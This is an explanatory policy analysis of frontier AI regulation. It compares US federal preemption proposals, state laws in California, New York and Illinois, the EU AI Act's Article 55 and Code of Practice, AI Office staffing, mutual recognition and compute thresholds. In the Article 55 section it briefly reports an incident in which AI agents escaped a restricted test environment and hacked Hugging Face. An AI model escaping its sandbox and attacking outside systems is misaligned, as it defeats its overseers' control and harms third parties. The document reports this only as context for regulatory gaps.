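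The outcome depends on whether the statute requires a judge to compare the two audit laws as a whole or duty by duty. If the judge compares whole laws, the state's could easily count as weaker and be preempted, and the extra check on the weights would be lost. If the judge compares individual duties, both laws can apply. The developer would carry out the full federal audit and check the weights again six months later, as long as the state accepted the federal audit as one of the two it requires. That makes eleven checks a year, more than either law requires alone. The state law's narrow scope does no harm because the federal duty still covers everything else.

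Comparing individual duties therefore seems the better approach. The bill could say that a state duty survives whenever a developer can meet both it and the federal one. Some disputes would remain. If a state made developers publish their audit reports in full, while federal law let them remove details useful to hackers, the state law would give the public more information but perhaps less security, and judges who agreed on the facts could still disagree about which law protects people more.

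It is not yet clear who would decide whether a state law is stricter than the federal minimum. Older federal laws offer two models. The medical privacy rules preserve "more stringent" state laws and define the term in some detail, mostly leaving courts to apply it. The financial privacy law of 1999 lets a federal agency decide whether a state law gives greater protection. An agency would probably be quicker and more consistent. But the July bill gives its rulemaking power to the Commerce Department, which answers to a president who has spent a year trying to override state AI laws. States would probably prefer the courts, although a developer could then keep a new law in doubt for years by suing.

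### Would companies face the same differences?

Technology companies can reasonably object that a federal minimum gives them very little. It would remove only weaker state laws, which a developer that meets the federal standard would usually satisfy anyway. That would save some duplicate paperwork but leave every stricter state law in place. Matt Schruers, the head of CCIA, told the December panel that the goal is a harmonised national approach, not preemption for its own sake.

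He gave the example of online safety laws that require companies to verify users' ages while restricting the personal information they can use to do it. Butler's plan would not necessarily solve this kind of problem, because conflict preemption settles clashes between federal and state law, not between states. If two states made incompatible demands and neither conflicted with federal law, both would stand.

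Butler replies that a strong enough federal law would itself become the common standard. States would have less reason to add duties if Congress had already adopted the best ones. The existing statutes give this some support, since all three already make some room for equivalent federal rules. The three laws also differ mostly in degree, so a developer can usually comply with all of them by following the strictest. Schruers's example comes from another field, and nobody has yet identified two frontier AI duties that a company cannot obey together.

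The reply is weaker for future laws, because a federal floor would not stop two states from imposing incompatible rules on how developers train models. Congress could deal with that danger by setting a ceiling for rules on training methods, where a developer can make only one choice for the whole country. It could still set a floor for disclosure, audits and incident reports, where a developer can meet several states' requirements at once.

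### After the November elections

In September, Obernolte hoped for a hearing on the FRONTIER Act in November and possibly a floor vote in December, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). The elections then gave Democrats majorities of at least 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate, Lau and colleagues report. From January, Democrats can pass Trahan's version of the bill in the House without any Republican votes.

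The Senate is harder because most bills need 60 votes there to end debate, so at least four Republicans would have to agree. President Trump might also veto a bill that expressly protects stronger state laws, since he has tried to remove such laws. If every member voted, overriding him would take about 31 House Republicans and 11 Republican senators. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) counts 11 co-sponsors from both parties for the FRONTIER Act, but they signed on to the July bill and may not all accept a federal minimum that states can exceed.

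Public opinion favours more regulation but does not settle who should write it. Hendrix cites an Annenberg survey in which 65 percent of Americans, including 53 percent of Republicans, said the government had done too little to regulate AI. Crowell & Moring cite an exit poll in which 56 percent of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. Because the question combined AI with data centres, many of those voters may have been thinking about electricity bills. Broadband Breakfast reports that four months after the White House attacked Fiefia's bill, he still beat a sitting state senator in a Republican primary by 69.5 to 30.5 percent. However, one local primary is weak evidence of voters' views on AI policy.

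The elections also strengthened the states' position. Democrats gained six governorships, for a total of 30, and took full control of six more state governments. More states may therefore pass frontier laws before Congress does. Companies would then face more rules and might be readier to accept a strong federal standard in exchange for some uniformity. That standard may not come soon. At the December panel, Fiefia was not confident that Congress could pass a comprehensive law within a year, Butler did not expect a president to sign one in that time, and Schruers expected some movement but questioned how comprehensive it would be.

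## The case for a public supervisor, as in the European Union

The American dispute is mostly about which legislature should write the rules. Supporters of the European approach think that who checks compliance matters at least as much. A developer designs and runs its own safety tests, keeps the results and chooses the release date, and delay costs it money. If outsiders see only what the company publishes, they cannot easily tell a careful evaluation from a careless one. California lets developers set their own safety thresholds. In the EU, a public body can demand the evidence behind a company's claims and decide that its safeguards are inadequate.

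Supporters want a single supervisor because a developer can sell the same model throughout the EU. Without one, national supervisors would either examine the same model 27 times or leave the work to whichever country hosts the company's European headquarters. The EU took the second approach with its data protection law. Ireland became the lead regulator for most of the large American technology companies, and critics in other member states complained for years that its cases moved too slowly.

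The AI Act avoids this by making the AI Office the only supervisor of general-purpose models, while national authorities check AI systems already on the market (European Parliamentary Research Service, 2026). The office's powers cover any company that offers a model in the EU, wherever it is based (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The EU also needs only one team of specialists, which helps because so few people can judge a frontier developer's tests.

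Supervision is easier because there are few frontier developers. CERRE's *AI Governance and Geopolitics* (2026), a think-tank paper supported by Amazon and Microsoft, argues that governments can monitor a concentrated industry more easily, but that a few powerful companies can also resist a government or capture it. It recommends that the EU move over time towards more moderate state control and a more competitive industry.

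### The four duties in Article 55

The EU AI Act's *Article 55* applies to providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk. The Act uses that term for large-scale dangers specific to the most capable models, such as harm to public health, security or fundamental rights that could spread widely. Providers must:

- evaluate the model with standardised, state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial tests, in which testers deliberately try to make it behave dangerously;
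- assess and reduce systemic risks at EU level that may come from developing, releasing or using the model;
- record serious incidents and report them to the AI Office "without undue delay", along with possible corrective measures;
- protect the model and its physical infrastructure with adequate cybersecurity.

The duty to assess risks from development seems to cover dangers inside the company before release. But the Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. This became important in July 2026, when AI agents running on OpenAI models escaped a restricted test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) cites a New York Times report that it was unclear whether the Act could be enforced in this case, because it generally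 exempts testing before release.

Article 55 sets no numerical standard for any of the four duties. It does not specify how many tests are enough, how much risk may remain or how long a delay is undue. When legislators finished the text in 2024, experts had not agreed on standard tests for risks such as a model helping someone build a biological weapon. Any method written into the Act might soon have been out of date, and amending an EU regulation can take years.

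The legislators therefore left the detail to a code of practice, which the AI Office reviews at least every two years. Providers may rely on the code until the EU has a *harmonised standard*, a technical standard that European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. A company that follows such a standard is legally presumed to comply with the duties it covers, but signing the code brings no such presumption.

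### How the Code works

Thirteen independent experts wrote the Code with input from more than 1,000 companies, academics, civil society groups and others (European Commission, *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available*, 2025). The AI Office had appointed the experts as chairs and vice-chairs of four working groups (European Commission, *Commission publishes first draft of General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence Code of Practice*, 2024). Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award-winning computer scientist, chaired the group on technical risk mitigation, and Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament, led the group on companies' internal risk management (BABL AI, *EU AI Office Kicks Off Development of General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*).

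*Europe's General-Purpose AI Rulebook* (Jackson, 2025) reports that the final text was due on 2 May 2025 but came out on 10 July. Companies then had about three weeks to study it before their duties began on 2 August. The AI Office promised to be patient with signatories that could not carry out every commitment immediately.

Two of the Code's three chapters, on transparency and copyright, apply to all providers of general-purpose models. The third, on safety and security, turns the broad wording of Article 55 into procedures. Before release, a provider must prepare a Model Report on how it assesses and reduces systemic risk, and it must keep the report current and guard against theft, unauthorised access and unauthorised release throughout the model's life (Jones Day, *EU AI Act European Commission Publishes General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, 2025). Its evaluations must be reproducible,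 and it must use them in deciding whether the risk is acceptable, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission and AI Board determined General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence Code of Practice*. The Code also sets deadlines for incident reports.

According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the Commission focuses on whether a provider that signs the Code keeps to it, so the provider does not have to justify its own method of compliance. Bertuzzi (2025), in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*, also expected signatories to face smaller fines. Signatories may withdraw at any time, and the Commission will invite them to sign any updated version. Companies could therefore decline a stricter Code, which gives the Commission a reason to be cautious about tightening it.

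A provider that does not sign the Code must tell the AI Office what measures it has taken and explain how they meet its legal duties. The Commission suggests a *gap analysis*, which compares those measures with the Code's. It also warns that non-signatories may receive more requests for information and for access to their models, because the AI Office will know less about how they comply.

### Who has signed

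*The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, from the European Commission, listed 21 full signatories in September 2026, and xAI as a signatory to one chapter. The largest developers divide as follows.

| Position | Developers | What they must show |
|---|---|---|
| Signed all three chapters | Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI | That they keep to the Code |
| Signed only the safety and security chapter | xAI | That they keep to that chapter, and that they meet the transparency and copyright duties by other means |
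| Not on the list | Meta, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI | That they meet all the duties that apply to them by other means |

The list has become shorter since August 2025, when Euronews' *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (2025) reported 26 names. All the large companies in that report are still on the list, so the departures seem to be smaller firms. The absence of the Chinese developers could matter more, because the AI Office has to supervise them too and, without their signatures, starts with less information about how they comply.

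### Does the Code go further than the Act?

When Meta refused to sign the Code in July 2025, Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, said the Code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. xAI agreed that part of the Act and the Code promotes safety, but called other requirements "profoundly detrimental to innovation" and the copyright provisions over-reach, as The Decoder's *Google agrees to sign the EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) reports. Google signed but warned of unintended consequences. Most of the leading Western developers, including xAI, have accepted the safety chapter, perhaps because it is close to what they already do, or because they expected refusing to be worse for them.

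Kaplan had a point about the text, since Article 55 does not mention a Model Report or require a provider to finish one before release. The Act also allows other adequate means of compliance, so the Code does not by itself impose a legal duty on a company that has not signed it. But a provider could hardly prove it had assessed a model's risks without writing the assessment down.

The objection is stronger in practice. If a non-signatory has to explain how its measures differ from the Code's, the Code becomes the standard even for a company that rejected it. The Commission does put pressure on companies to join, though the US administration overstated this when, as Bertuzzi notes, it accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign. Meta declined to sign, and any signatory can leave.

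Bengio has argued that AI companies should not grade their own work. This is a good reason to have an outside examiner, but whether these particular requirements fall within the Act, as Meta has questioned, is a separate legal issue. The EU's courts would have to decide it in a dispute.

Companies also still assess much of their own compliance under the Code. The provider writes the Model Report and makes the first judgment on whether the remaining risk is acceptable. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) summarises a November open letter to EU leaders from three AI policy groups, The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain. The groups complain that the most demanding duties rest on providers' own declarations, and they want the EU to be able to verify those declarations, for example on training compute and test results. In effect, the European system is self-assessment that a public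 body can check, and its value depends on how often and how well the AI Office does so.

### The AI Office, the AI Board and the Scientific Panel

The AI Office is part of the Commission rather than an independent agency, so the officials who examine a model answer to commissioners who must also think about trade with the United States. Soares (2026) reports in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* that President Trump threatened the EU with "a very big price" in July, after the Commission announced an €890 million fine for Google under a different law. Nobody has shown that such threats have changed a decision on AI, but an independent agency would be less exposed to them.

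The AI Board consists of representatives of the member states. It advises the Commission and helps national authorities apply the Act consistently, but it does not supervise model providers. Its main contribution to the frontier rules so far has been to confirm, with the Commission, that the Code was adequate. At its tenth meeting, on 18 November 2026, the Board endorsed rules for electing its own chair to a two-year term. Ireland chaired that meeting because it held the rotating presidency of the EU Council.

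The Scientific Panel is made up of independent experts, with Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh as chair and Nicolas Moës as vice-chair. It can send the Commission a *qualified alert* about a model, and the Commission then decides whether to designate the model as one with systemic risk, according to Steptoe's *EU AI Act obligations for GPAI models now applicable*. This lets outside scientists draw attention to a dangerous model that falls below the compute threshold.

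### Does the AI Office have enough people?

A Commission official told Soares in July 2026 that the AI Office had 145 staff in six teams, with 38 people on AI safety and 34 on regulation and compliance. Other counts of the safety team range from 36 to just over 40. Soares also reported that the Commission had proposed 38 new posts, which depend on the EU's 2027 budget. AP's *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (2026) reported less precisely that the EU was adding 38 people to monitor AI companies.

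If the safety team divided its 38 people equally among the ten developers in the table above, each developer would get fewer than four. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* reports that Pour Demain has recommended at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030. Even if the EU funded all 38 new posts and everyone in the safety and compliance teams worked on such models, the total would be 110.

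Recruitment has been slow. In 2025 the office had more than 125 staff and planned to hire 35 more by the end of the year, according to Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*. That would have brought the total to about 160 if nobody had left, but in July 2026 it was 145. The safety unit had no permanent head from mid-2024 until the end of 2025. tportal's *Bruxelles povlači kočnicu najmoćnijim tvrtkama*, a Croatian article based on Politico's reporting, says that the unit's new head, Matthieu Delescluse, has a doctorate in neuroscience but no direct experience of AI safety.

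The Commission responds that it has the right kind of staff. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, told the European Parliament that the safety unit had more than 40 people, most of them with technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity (quoted in Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*). Transformer's list of early recruits supports her claim, as it includes people from Google, the University of Oxford and the UK's AI Security Institute.

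The office has also engaged researchers from METR, a Californian non-profit that tests AI models, according to 24 Chasa's *Страхове от AI разтърсиха Силициевата долина, Европа обаче остава спокойна*, a Bulgarian article that draws partly on Politico. OpenAI also brought in METR, to investigate the Hugging Face attack. These researchers give the office skills it could not quickly build, but sharing experts with the companies it supervises makes its judgment somewhat less independent.

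Even a supervisor with good staff needs access to the models it examines. The EU waited about three months for access to Anthropic's most powerful model, according to Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, three months later* (2026). Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament and an ally of the Commission's president, said in the autumn that enforcement was "not on the level" he would like. The Commission has since asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more information about their recent safety incidents.

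Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a group that wants the Commission to use its powers early, told Soares that the office should focus on the few providers with the most capable models. This seems sensible for a team of about 40, though it would leave less time for a smaller developer whose model turned out to be dangerous. Touzet expected the first three to six months of enforcement, a period that ends in early February 2027, to "set the tone for years".

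## The case for separate rulebooks that recognise one another

The EU is unlikely to leave the regulation of frontier models to the US federal government, which is even less likely to adopt the AI Act. A fourth view treats separate rulebooks as permanent and tries to make them easier to comply with. Each authority would keep its own rules but accept work a developer had already done for another authority, so that developers would not have to prove the same thing several times.

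The Council on Foreign Relations' *Fragmentation in AI Governance Is the New Normal. Time to Embrace It* argues that hope of global AI governance ended in 2025. The EU, China, American states and dozens of other countries were building incompatible rules, and the essay predicts that companies that learn to work with them will shape AI's future. Its reasoning is mostly about adoption. Banks use AI for credit decisions and drug companies use it to develop diagnostics, so governance will develop around each use. This argument applies poorly to frontier models, because a developer trains one model for all of those uses.

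Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold, in *AI regulation*, reach a similar forecast by treating regulation as a game. A government regulates conduct inside its borders. Companies then comply, leave, or move the regulated activity abroad while still serving the same customers. Google, for example, scanned books in the United States, where copyright law was more permissive, and offered the resulting service in Europe too. The government can tolerate this or extend its law beyond its borders. When several governments play, the result depends on how far their preferences differ and how much companies lose by adapting their products to each market. There are four possible outcomes:

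- local regimes coexist because adaptation is cheap, as with consumer protection rules;
- governments harmonise their rules because differences cost too much, as they partly did in antitrust;
- companies choose to apply one strict jurisdiction's rule everywhere;
- markets fragment, and some companies withdraw, as Google and Meta did from China.

For AI, the three scholars expect fragmentation with "occasional bursts of cooperation", because governments have too much at stake to let a rival write the rules. Their forecast also covers privacy, copyright and access to data, where the disputes are sharper. Frontier safety laws look closer to the first outcome because they mostly require documents, which a company can rewrite far more cheaply than it can retrain a model.

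### What nine frameworks have in common

CSIS compared nine texts as they stood in June 2026. Six were state bills: California's SB 53 and the vetoed SB 1047, New York's RAISE Act, Illinois's SB 315, and the pending bills in Michigan and Massachusetts. The others were the safety chapter of the EU's Code of Practice, the Seoul commitments, and a model framework that Anthropic had proposed to legislators. Under all nine, a developer must write a safety framework, publish it (redacted if necessary), assess its models' risks, and act to reduce them. Eight also required security measures, and seven mentioned protection for whistleblowers.

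The nine texts are not independent evidence, however, because the state bills' drafters borrowed from one another and Anthropic wrote its proposal to influence laws of this kind.

CSIS gives much the same explanation for the agreement. Yoshua Bengio publicly supported SB 1047 and began work on the EU Code soon after the veto. Rishi Bommasani, a Stanford researcher, was vice-chair of one of the Code's working groups and co-wrote the expert report that followed the veto in California. The same few companies, including Meta, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI, lobbied on all the texts. It would be some evidence that the four duties were right if legislators had arrived at them separately, but the evidence is much weaker when the same people carried them from one process to the next. The overlap still saves work for a company that has to comply.

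The agreement is about procedure. The EU covers more models and more kinds of harm than any of the state laws.

### The Brussels and California effects

The third outcome in the list above is the *Brussels effect*, in which companies apply an EU rule worldwide because making a separate European product would cost more. Lancieri and colleagues give the example of Apple, which put USB-C connectors on all its new iPhones after the EU required them, although it could have kept its own connector elsewhere. The effect needs a large market with a strict rule, a product that is expensive to make in different versions for different markets, and other governments that do not object.

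In the United States, California's rules can become national benchmarks, which is known as the *California effect*. Wharton's *Developments in Accountable AI* cites the state's vehicle emission standards and privacy law as examples and suggests that SB 53 could do the same for AI. Davis Wright Tremaine go further, saying that the California, New York and Illinois laws have effectively set a national compliance standard.

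That is accurate for what companies publish and less accurate for what they tell governments in confidence. Anyone in Ohio can read a framework that California made a developer put on its website, but SB 53 gives Ohio officials no right to a copy of an incident report sent to California's Office of Emergency Services.

Neither effect explains why the statutes resemble one another, because both work through companies' choices and leave the law elsewhere unchanged. New York and Illinois wrote California's definitions into their own statutes. Governor Hochul said New York's law built on California's to create "a unified benchmark", according to Andrews in *Hochul enacts New York’s AI safety and transparency bill*. The law firm alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* calls the same law "another unique state standard", partly because New York allows 72 hours for an incident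 report and California 15 days. Both descriptions are fair. A company that reports within 72 hours everywhere meets both deadlines, but it is then following New York's rule in California.

### Clauses that accept another authority's rule

Recognition requires an authority to agree in law that complying with someone else's rule counts as complying with its own. The clauses in the three state statutes do this only for federal rules.

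| State | What a federal rule can stand in for | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|
| California | Incident reporting | The rule's reporting standards are substantially equivalent or stricter, and it aims to assess, detect or mitigate catastrophic risk |
| New York | Incident reporting | The rule's standards are substantially equivalent or stricter, and the developer sends the state a copy of each federal report at the same time |
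| Illinois | The Act's requirements, to the extent that the developer meets the federal ones | The rule matches the state's on incident reporting, treatment of catastrophic risk and independent audits |

Under California's SB 53, the Office of Emergency Services may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document for developers to follow, according to the bill's text on Counsel Stack, a legal database. If a developer declares that it will follow the designated rule, the state treats the developer as compliant to the extent that it does. If the developer then breaks the federal rule, it also breaks California law. A federal guidance document, which normally binds nobody, could therefore become enforceable against any developer that chose to rely on it.

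New York's mechanism differs from California's in its duty to send copies, although Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) says it mirrors California's. California's clause accepts a federal rule under which the state receives no reports, while New York's office would still receive a copy of every report.

Wilson Sonsini, a law firm, calls the Illinois clause broader than the other two. It lets a federal rule replace more of the state's law, but makes it harder for the rule to qualify. If Congress passed a law on incident reports alone, California and New York could accept it, but Illinois could not because the law would not require audits. A developer would then have to keep reporting to Illinois separately. Even a federal rule that qualified might not replace the whole Act. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* reads the clause as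 covering only the "corresponding requirements" of the state Act, which would probably leave the whistleblower rules in place.

The FRONTIER Act as introduced in July requires both audits and incident reports, so it might meet Illinois's requirements. But it would also preempt the state duties, so the recognition clauses would have little effect. They would matter much more under Representative Trahan's November outline, which leaves stricter state laws in force. A developer could then face federal and state duties on the same subject, and recognition would spare it from doing the work twice.

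None of the three clauses accepts EU rules or another state's. A different Illinois bill, the General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), would have accepted both. As introduced in February, it protected developers from liability for critical harms they had not caused intentionally or recklessly, provided they published a safety protocol and a transparency report. A developer with a similar protocol could meet those conditions by agreeing to be bound by the requirements adopted under Article 56 of the EU AI Act, which provides for codes of practice. It could also sign a testing agreement with a federal agency or comply with another state's substantially similar framework. The European option was generous because it required only an agreement to be bound, not proof of compliance.

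The EU's rules for general-purpose models have no matching clause recognising compliance with American law. A provider that has not signed the Code of Practice can offer its Californian framework as evidence of compliance, but the AI Office will judge that framework against the duties in the AI Act.

### One safety framework in three places

A large developer that has signed the Code's safety chapter might release a new model in March 2027, when New York's law will be in force. It would start from the framework it has already published for California.

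| Duty | Done for California | Added for New York | Added for Brussels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Published, covering ten subjects | The same subjects "in detail" | Societal risks, such as large-scale manipulation |
| Document for the new model | Transparency report with summaries of risk assessments | Nothing | Model Report, including whether the remaining risk is acceptable |
| Outside evaluation | Say how far outsiders were involved | Nothing | An outside evaluation, with two exceptions |
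| Ordinary incident deadline | 15 days | 72 hours | Two to fifteen days, depending on the harm |

The developer can use the same account of its capability thresholds, protection of model weights and internal governance in all three places, along with the same test results on weapons and cyberattacks. Writing the framework to New York's wording from the start makes sense, since a text detailed enough for New York should also satisfy California. Both states also call for summaries of risks from internal use of the model, normally every three months, and one summary can serve both.

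New York also requires a disclosure statement, which the developer must renew at least every two years. The state may fine the developer up to $1,000 a day for failing to comply, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The RAISE Act vs. SB 53*. Complying with the European Union's rules takes more work because the developer has to assess additional risks. It may need new tests of how well the model manipulates people, for example, because bioweapons tests don't measure that.

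If a developer puts everything into a single document, including its European promises on manipulation, and publishes it for California, breaking those promises could count as failing to follow its own framework, which the state can penalise. A common core with a separate European annex would probably be safer.

### Common standards and formats

Faveri, Shank and colleagues (2025), in *Aiming for AI Interoperability*, distinguish two kinds of interoperability. *Regulatory interoperability* is deliberate consistency between rules, such as when several countries put the same standard into their laws. *Technical interoperability* means that different systems can connect and exchange data. Their proposals include open software standards and tools that map the requirements of one rulebook onto another.

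The state laws leave room for this. California's framework must explain how the developer incorporates national and international standards, as GovBuddy notes. If standards bodies agreed on a test for cyberattack skills, a developer could cite the same test in every jurisdiction. Illinois, unlike California and New York, also requires the risk summaries in transparency reports to be machine-readable, so that software can help check developers' claims. But a machine-readable format is not enough to compare models if one company records the share of test questions its model answered correctly and another records how much its model helped a novice.

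Faveri and colleagues also propose certification as a unifying layer. Under their plan, governments would build verification systems in the third and fourth years and begin cross-border integration only in the fourth. That order seems right, but the timetable is slow for a technology whose leading models change several times a year.

### Similar words and different checks

Mutual recognition may be harder than the agreement CSIS found suggests. All nine frameworks require a risk assessment, but a developer can complete California's without studying threats to fundamental rights, which the EU Code covers.

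Outside checks differ even more. California and New York only require a developer to disclose how far it used third-party evaluators. The Code requires an outside evaluation unless the model is similar to one already considered safe or the provider cannot find suitable experts. Illinois requires an auditor to check whether the company has complied with its own framework and related duties, which is not the same as testing the model. An auditor in Illinois could find that a company had fully complied with a framework that the AI Office considered inadequate.

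Even specialists can miss such differences. CSIS gives Illinois's usual deadline for incident reports as 15 days, but the bill the General Assembly sent to the governor sets it at 72 hours. A company that relied on the 15-day figure, which may come from an earlier draft, could report 12 days late.

Recognition also depends on trust in the other authority's work, which can weaken quickly. European aviation regulators had largely relied on American certification of the Boeing 737 MAX, but after two crashes killed 346 people, they insisted on their own review before letting the plane fly again.

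The state clauses deal with only part of this problem. They compare the wording of a federal rule with the state's own, but not how well federal officials enforce it. State attorneys general could still act if they learned that a developer had broken the federal rule. New York's copies of reports would help its attorney general find out, but California and Illinois could accept a federal rule under which they received no reports.

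Accepting other states' laws would be riskier. Lancieri and colleagues describe how Ireland attracted technology companies with low taxes and light regulation while other EU countries bore some of the costs. An American state could do the same by copying California's statute and rarely enforcing it.

Independent auditors could provide some of the missing trust if authorities agreed on who was qualified. The June draft of the Great American AI Act would have required the federal government to license and oversee them, and a new Virginia law requires officials to study a similar system, according to DLA Piper (2026). Full recognition between Washington and Brussels seems a long way off. The AI Office could more realistically start by accepting a CAISI test report as evidence while keeping the right to repeat the test.

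## Which models and developers the rules cover

Governments can recognise one another's rules only for models that both sets of rules cover, and the EU covers many models that no American state does. Lawmakers decide which models and developers to cover by setting a threshold for the computation used in training, setting a threshold for the developer's revenue, or letting an authority designate models it considers dangerous. The EU combines a compute threshold with designation, while California, New York and Illinois combine a compute threshold with a revenue threshold.

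### The EU's steps

The AI Act defines a general-purpose model by its ability to do many different tasks well. Companies cannot easily check that, so the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) add a compute threshold. A model normally qualifies if its training took more than 10^23 operations and it can generate language, or turn text into images or video. That is roughly the compute used to train a model with a billion parameters on a large amount of data. The Commission had first proposed a different figure. It dropped several reference models below 10^23 because academic and non-profit groups had trained them purely for research.

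The figure is only an indication. A model that took 10^24 operations but can only transcribe speech falls outside the rules, as does one that only plays chess. The guidelines do not bind companies, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them. The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not* cites a count by Epoch AI, a research group that estimates the compute behind notable models. Epoch had found at least 201 models that used this much compute and another 126 that might have.

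The heavier duties begin at 10^25 operations. Article 51 of the Act presumes that a model above this line has "high-impact capabilities", meaning that it matches or exceeds the most advanced models. The Act treats a model with these capabilities as posing systemic risk. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the line or learning that it will. Because companies reserve their chips long before a large training run, the Commission expects them to estimate the number of operations before the run starts.

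A provider can argue that its model is an exception, but it has to supply the evidence, and its duties continue while the European Commission decides. It cannot base its argument on its safeguards, because the Commission reasons that a model with good safeguards still poses the risk those safeguards are meant to reduce. This seems right, since otherwise a company could escape supervision by promising to do what the supervisor is supposed to check.

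The Commission can also designate a model trained with less than 10^25 floating-point operations as posing systemic risk, either on its own initiative or after an alert from the Scientific Panel. The criteria in Annex XIII of the Act include the model's size, its benchmark results and how widely people use it across the EU, according to *What Open-Source Developers Need to Know about the EU AI Act's Rules*. The annex also presumes that a model has a high impact on the market once 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to it. Popularity can therefore count towards designation, although a model with few users could be just as useful to someone building a weapon.

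Providers of open-source models are exempt from some of the basic paperwork unless the model poses systemic risk. The licence must also be genuinely open, so one that makes companies with many users apply for separate permission does not qualify.

### Compute and revenue in the United States

In California, a company becomes a frontier developer when it starts training a model and intends to use more than 10^26 computing operations, even if it never releases the model. The EU's rules apply to models placed on the market, but the Commission also counts a model as placed on the market if a company uses it internally for processes essential to a service it sells.

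A frontier developer's duties then depend on its revenue. A developer with revenue of $500 million or less needs no safety framework, but it must still report critical safety incidents, avoid materially false statements about catastrophic risk, and publish a short report with each new frontier model. That report covers details such as the release date, supported languages and intended uses. The California State Assembly describes it as "high-level" in its analysis of the bill. CSIS overlooks these lighter duties when it describes California's law as covering only models whose developers have revenue above $500 million.

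New York adopted the same two tests by amending its law. MultiState reports that the RAISE Act originally applied to models that took more than 10^26 operations and cost over $100 million in compute. The New York State Senate's *Senate Bill 8828* (2026) amends the act to drop the cost test. Compute gets cheaper as chips improve, so the cost test would have exempted some later models even if they were trained with the same amount of compute.

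The revenue test counts income from any business, including affiliates, so a small laboratory owned by a large retailer would count as large. A laboratory with billions from investors but no product would not, even if it had trained the world's most capable model. Revenue is a reasonable measure of whether a company can afford to comply but a poor measure of how dangerous its models are.

The FRONTIER Act, as introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives in July, would partly close this gap by adding a spending test. A developer would count as large if, over the previous 36 months, it had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. A laboratory with $20 million a year in revenue and $3 billion in spending would be large under the federal bill but not in California. A laboratory with no revenue would not count as large under either. Very large developers,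 those with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in spending over the same 36 months, would face additional outside assessments.

### What goes into the count

Companies do much of their work on a model after the main training run. In *fine-tuning*, they train it further on selected examples. In *reinforcement learning*, the model tries a task many times, and the company adjusts the model's weights to favour successful attempts. Companies also use existing models to write *synthetic data* for training new ones. The EU and the American states count some of this work differently.

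| Compute used for | EU | California and New York |
|---|---|---|
| The developer's own fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | Counts | Counts |
| Writing synthetic data | Counts, including discarded samples, unless the data are public | The statutes do not mention it |
| Training a larger model whose outputs teach a smaller one | Does not count | The statutes do not mention it |
| Safety tests and other evaluations | Does not count | The statutes do not mention it |
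| Changes by another company | That company normally becomes a provider if it uses more than a third of the original compute | Unclear |

The row on larger models concerns *distillation*, in which a company trains a small model on the outputs of a bigger one. Much of the small model's ability then comes from the compute used to train the bigger one. New York's first version of the RAISE Act covered distilled models that cost at least $5 million in compute, but the legislature removed that clause. CSIS suggests that concern about DeepSeek-R1, a cheap and capable Chinese model, prompted the clause. CSIS also points out that companies may find other ways to make small models powerful, which a rule aimed at distillation would miss.

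The EU's rule for companies that modify another company's model is also easy to escape. If the second company cannot find out or estimate the original compute, it uses a third of the relevant EU threshold instead of a third of that compute. For a model with systemic risk, this is about 3.3 × 10^24 operations. The Commission acknowledges that few modifications currently reach its one-third line. Removing the safety training from a model with public weights takes only a tiny fraction of the original compute, yet may make the model much more dangerous. The Commission could depart from the one-third figure in such a case, because the underlying test is whether the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk, but a small company would have little warning that it might.

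California's wording leaves a different gap, because it seems to allow a frontier model with no frontier developer responsible for it. Suppose one company releases a model that took 6 × 10^25 operations to train, and another spends 5 × 10^25 on improving it. The second company has used well over a third of the original compute, so in the EU it becomes the provider of a model with systemic risk. The combined total of 1.1 × 10^26 also exceeds California's limit for a frontier model. But the text of SB 53 on GovBuddy defines a frontier developer as a person who has used, or intends to use, that much computing power. Neither company has done so alone, so on what seems the more natural reading, neither is a frontier developer. A court could read it differently, because the statute also counts "the original training run" without specifying whose.

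### How to estimate a model's compute

A company can estimate its compute from its hardware. It multiplies the number of chips by the seconds they ran, their maximum speed and the share of that speed they actually achieved. Outsiders rarely know these figures. If they know a language model's size and the amount of text used to train it, they can use a simpler formula from the annex to the Commission's guidelines:

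compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

A *token* is a word or part of a word. For each token, training takes about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and about four more to work out how to adjust the weights. The Commission gives the formula for *dense* models, which use all their parameters on every token. Many recent models are *mixtures of experts*, which use only some of their parameters on each token. For these, the usual practice is to count only the active parameters.

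Training a model with 400 billion active parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes an estimated 6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13), or 3.6 × 10^25, operations. The EU would presume that this model poses systemic risk, but California's frontier law would not cover it.

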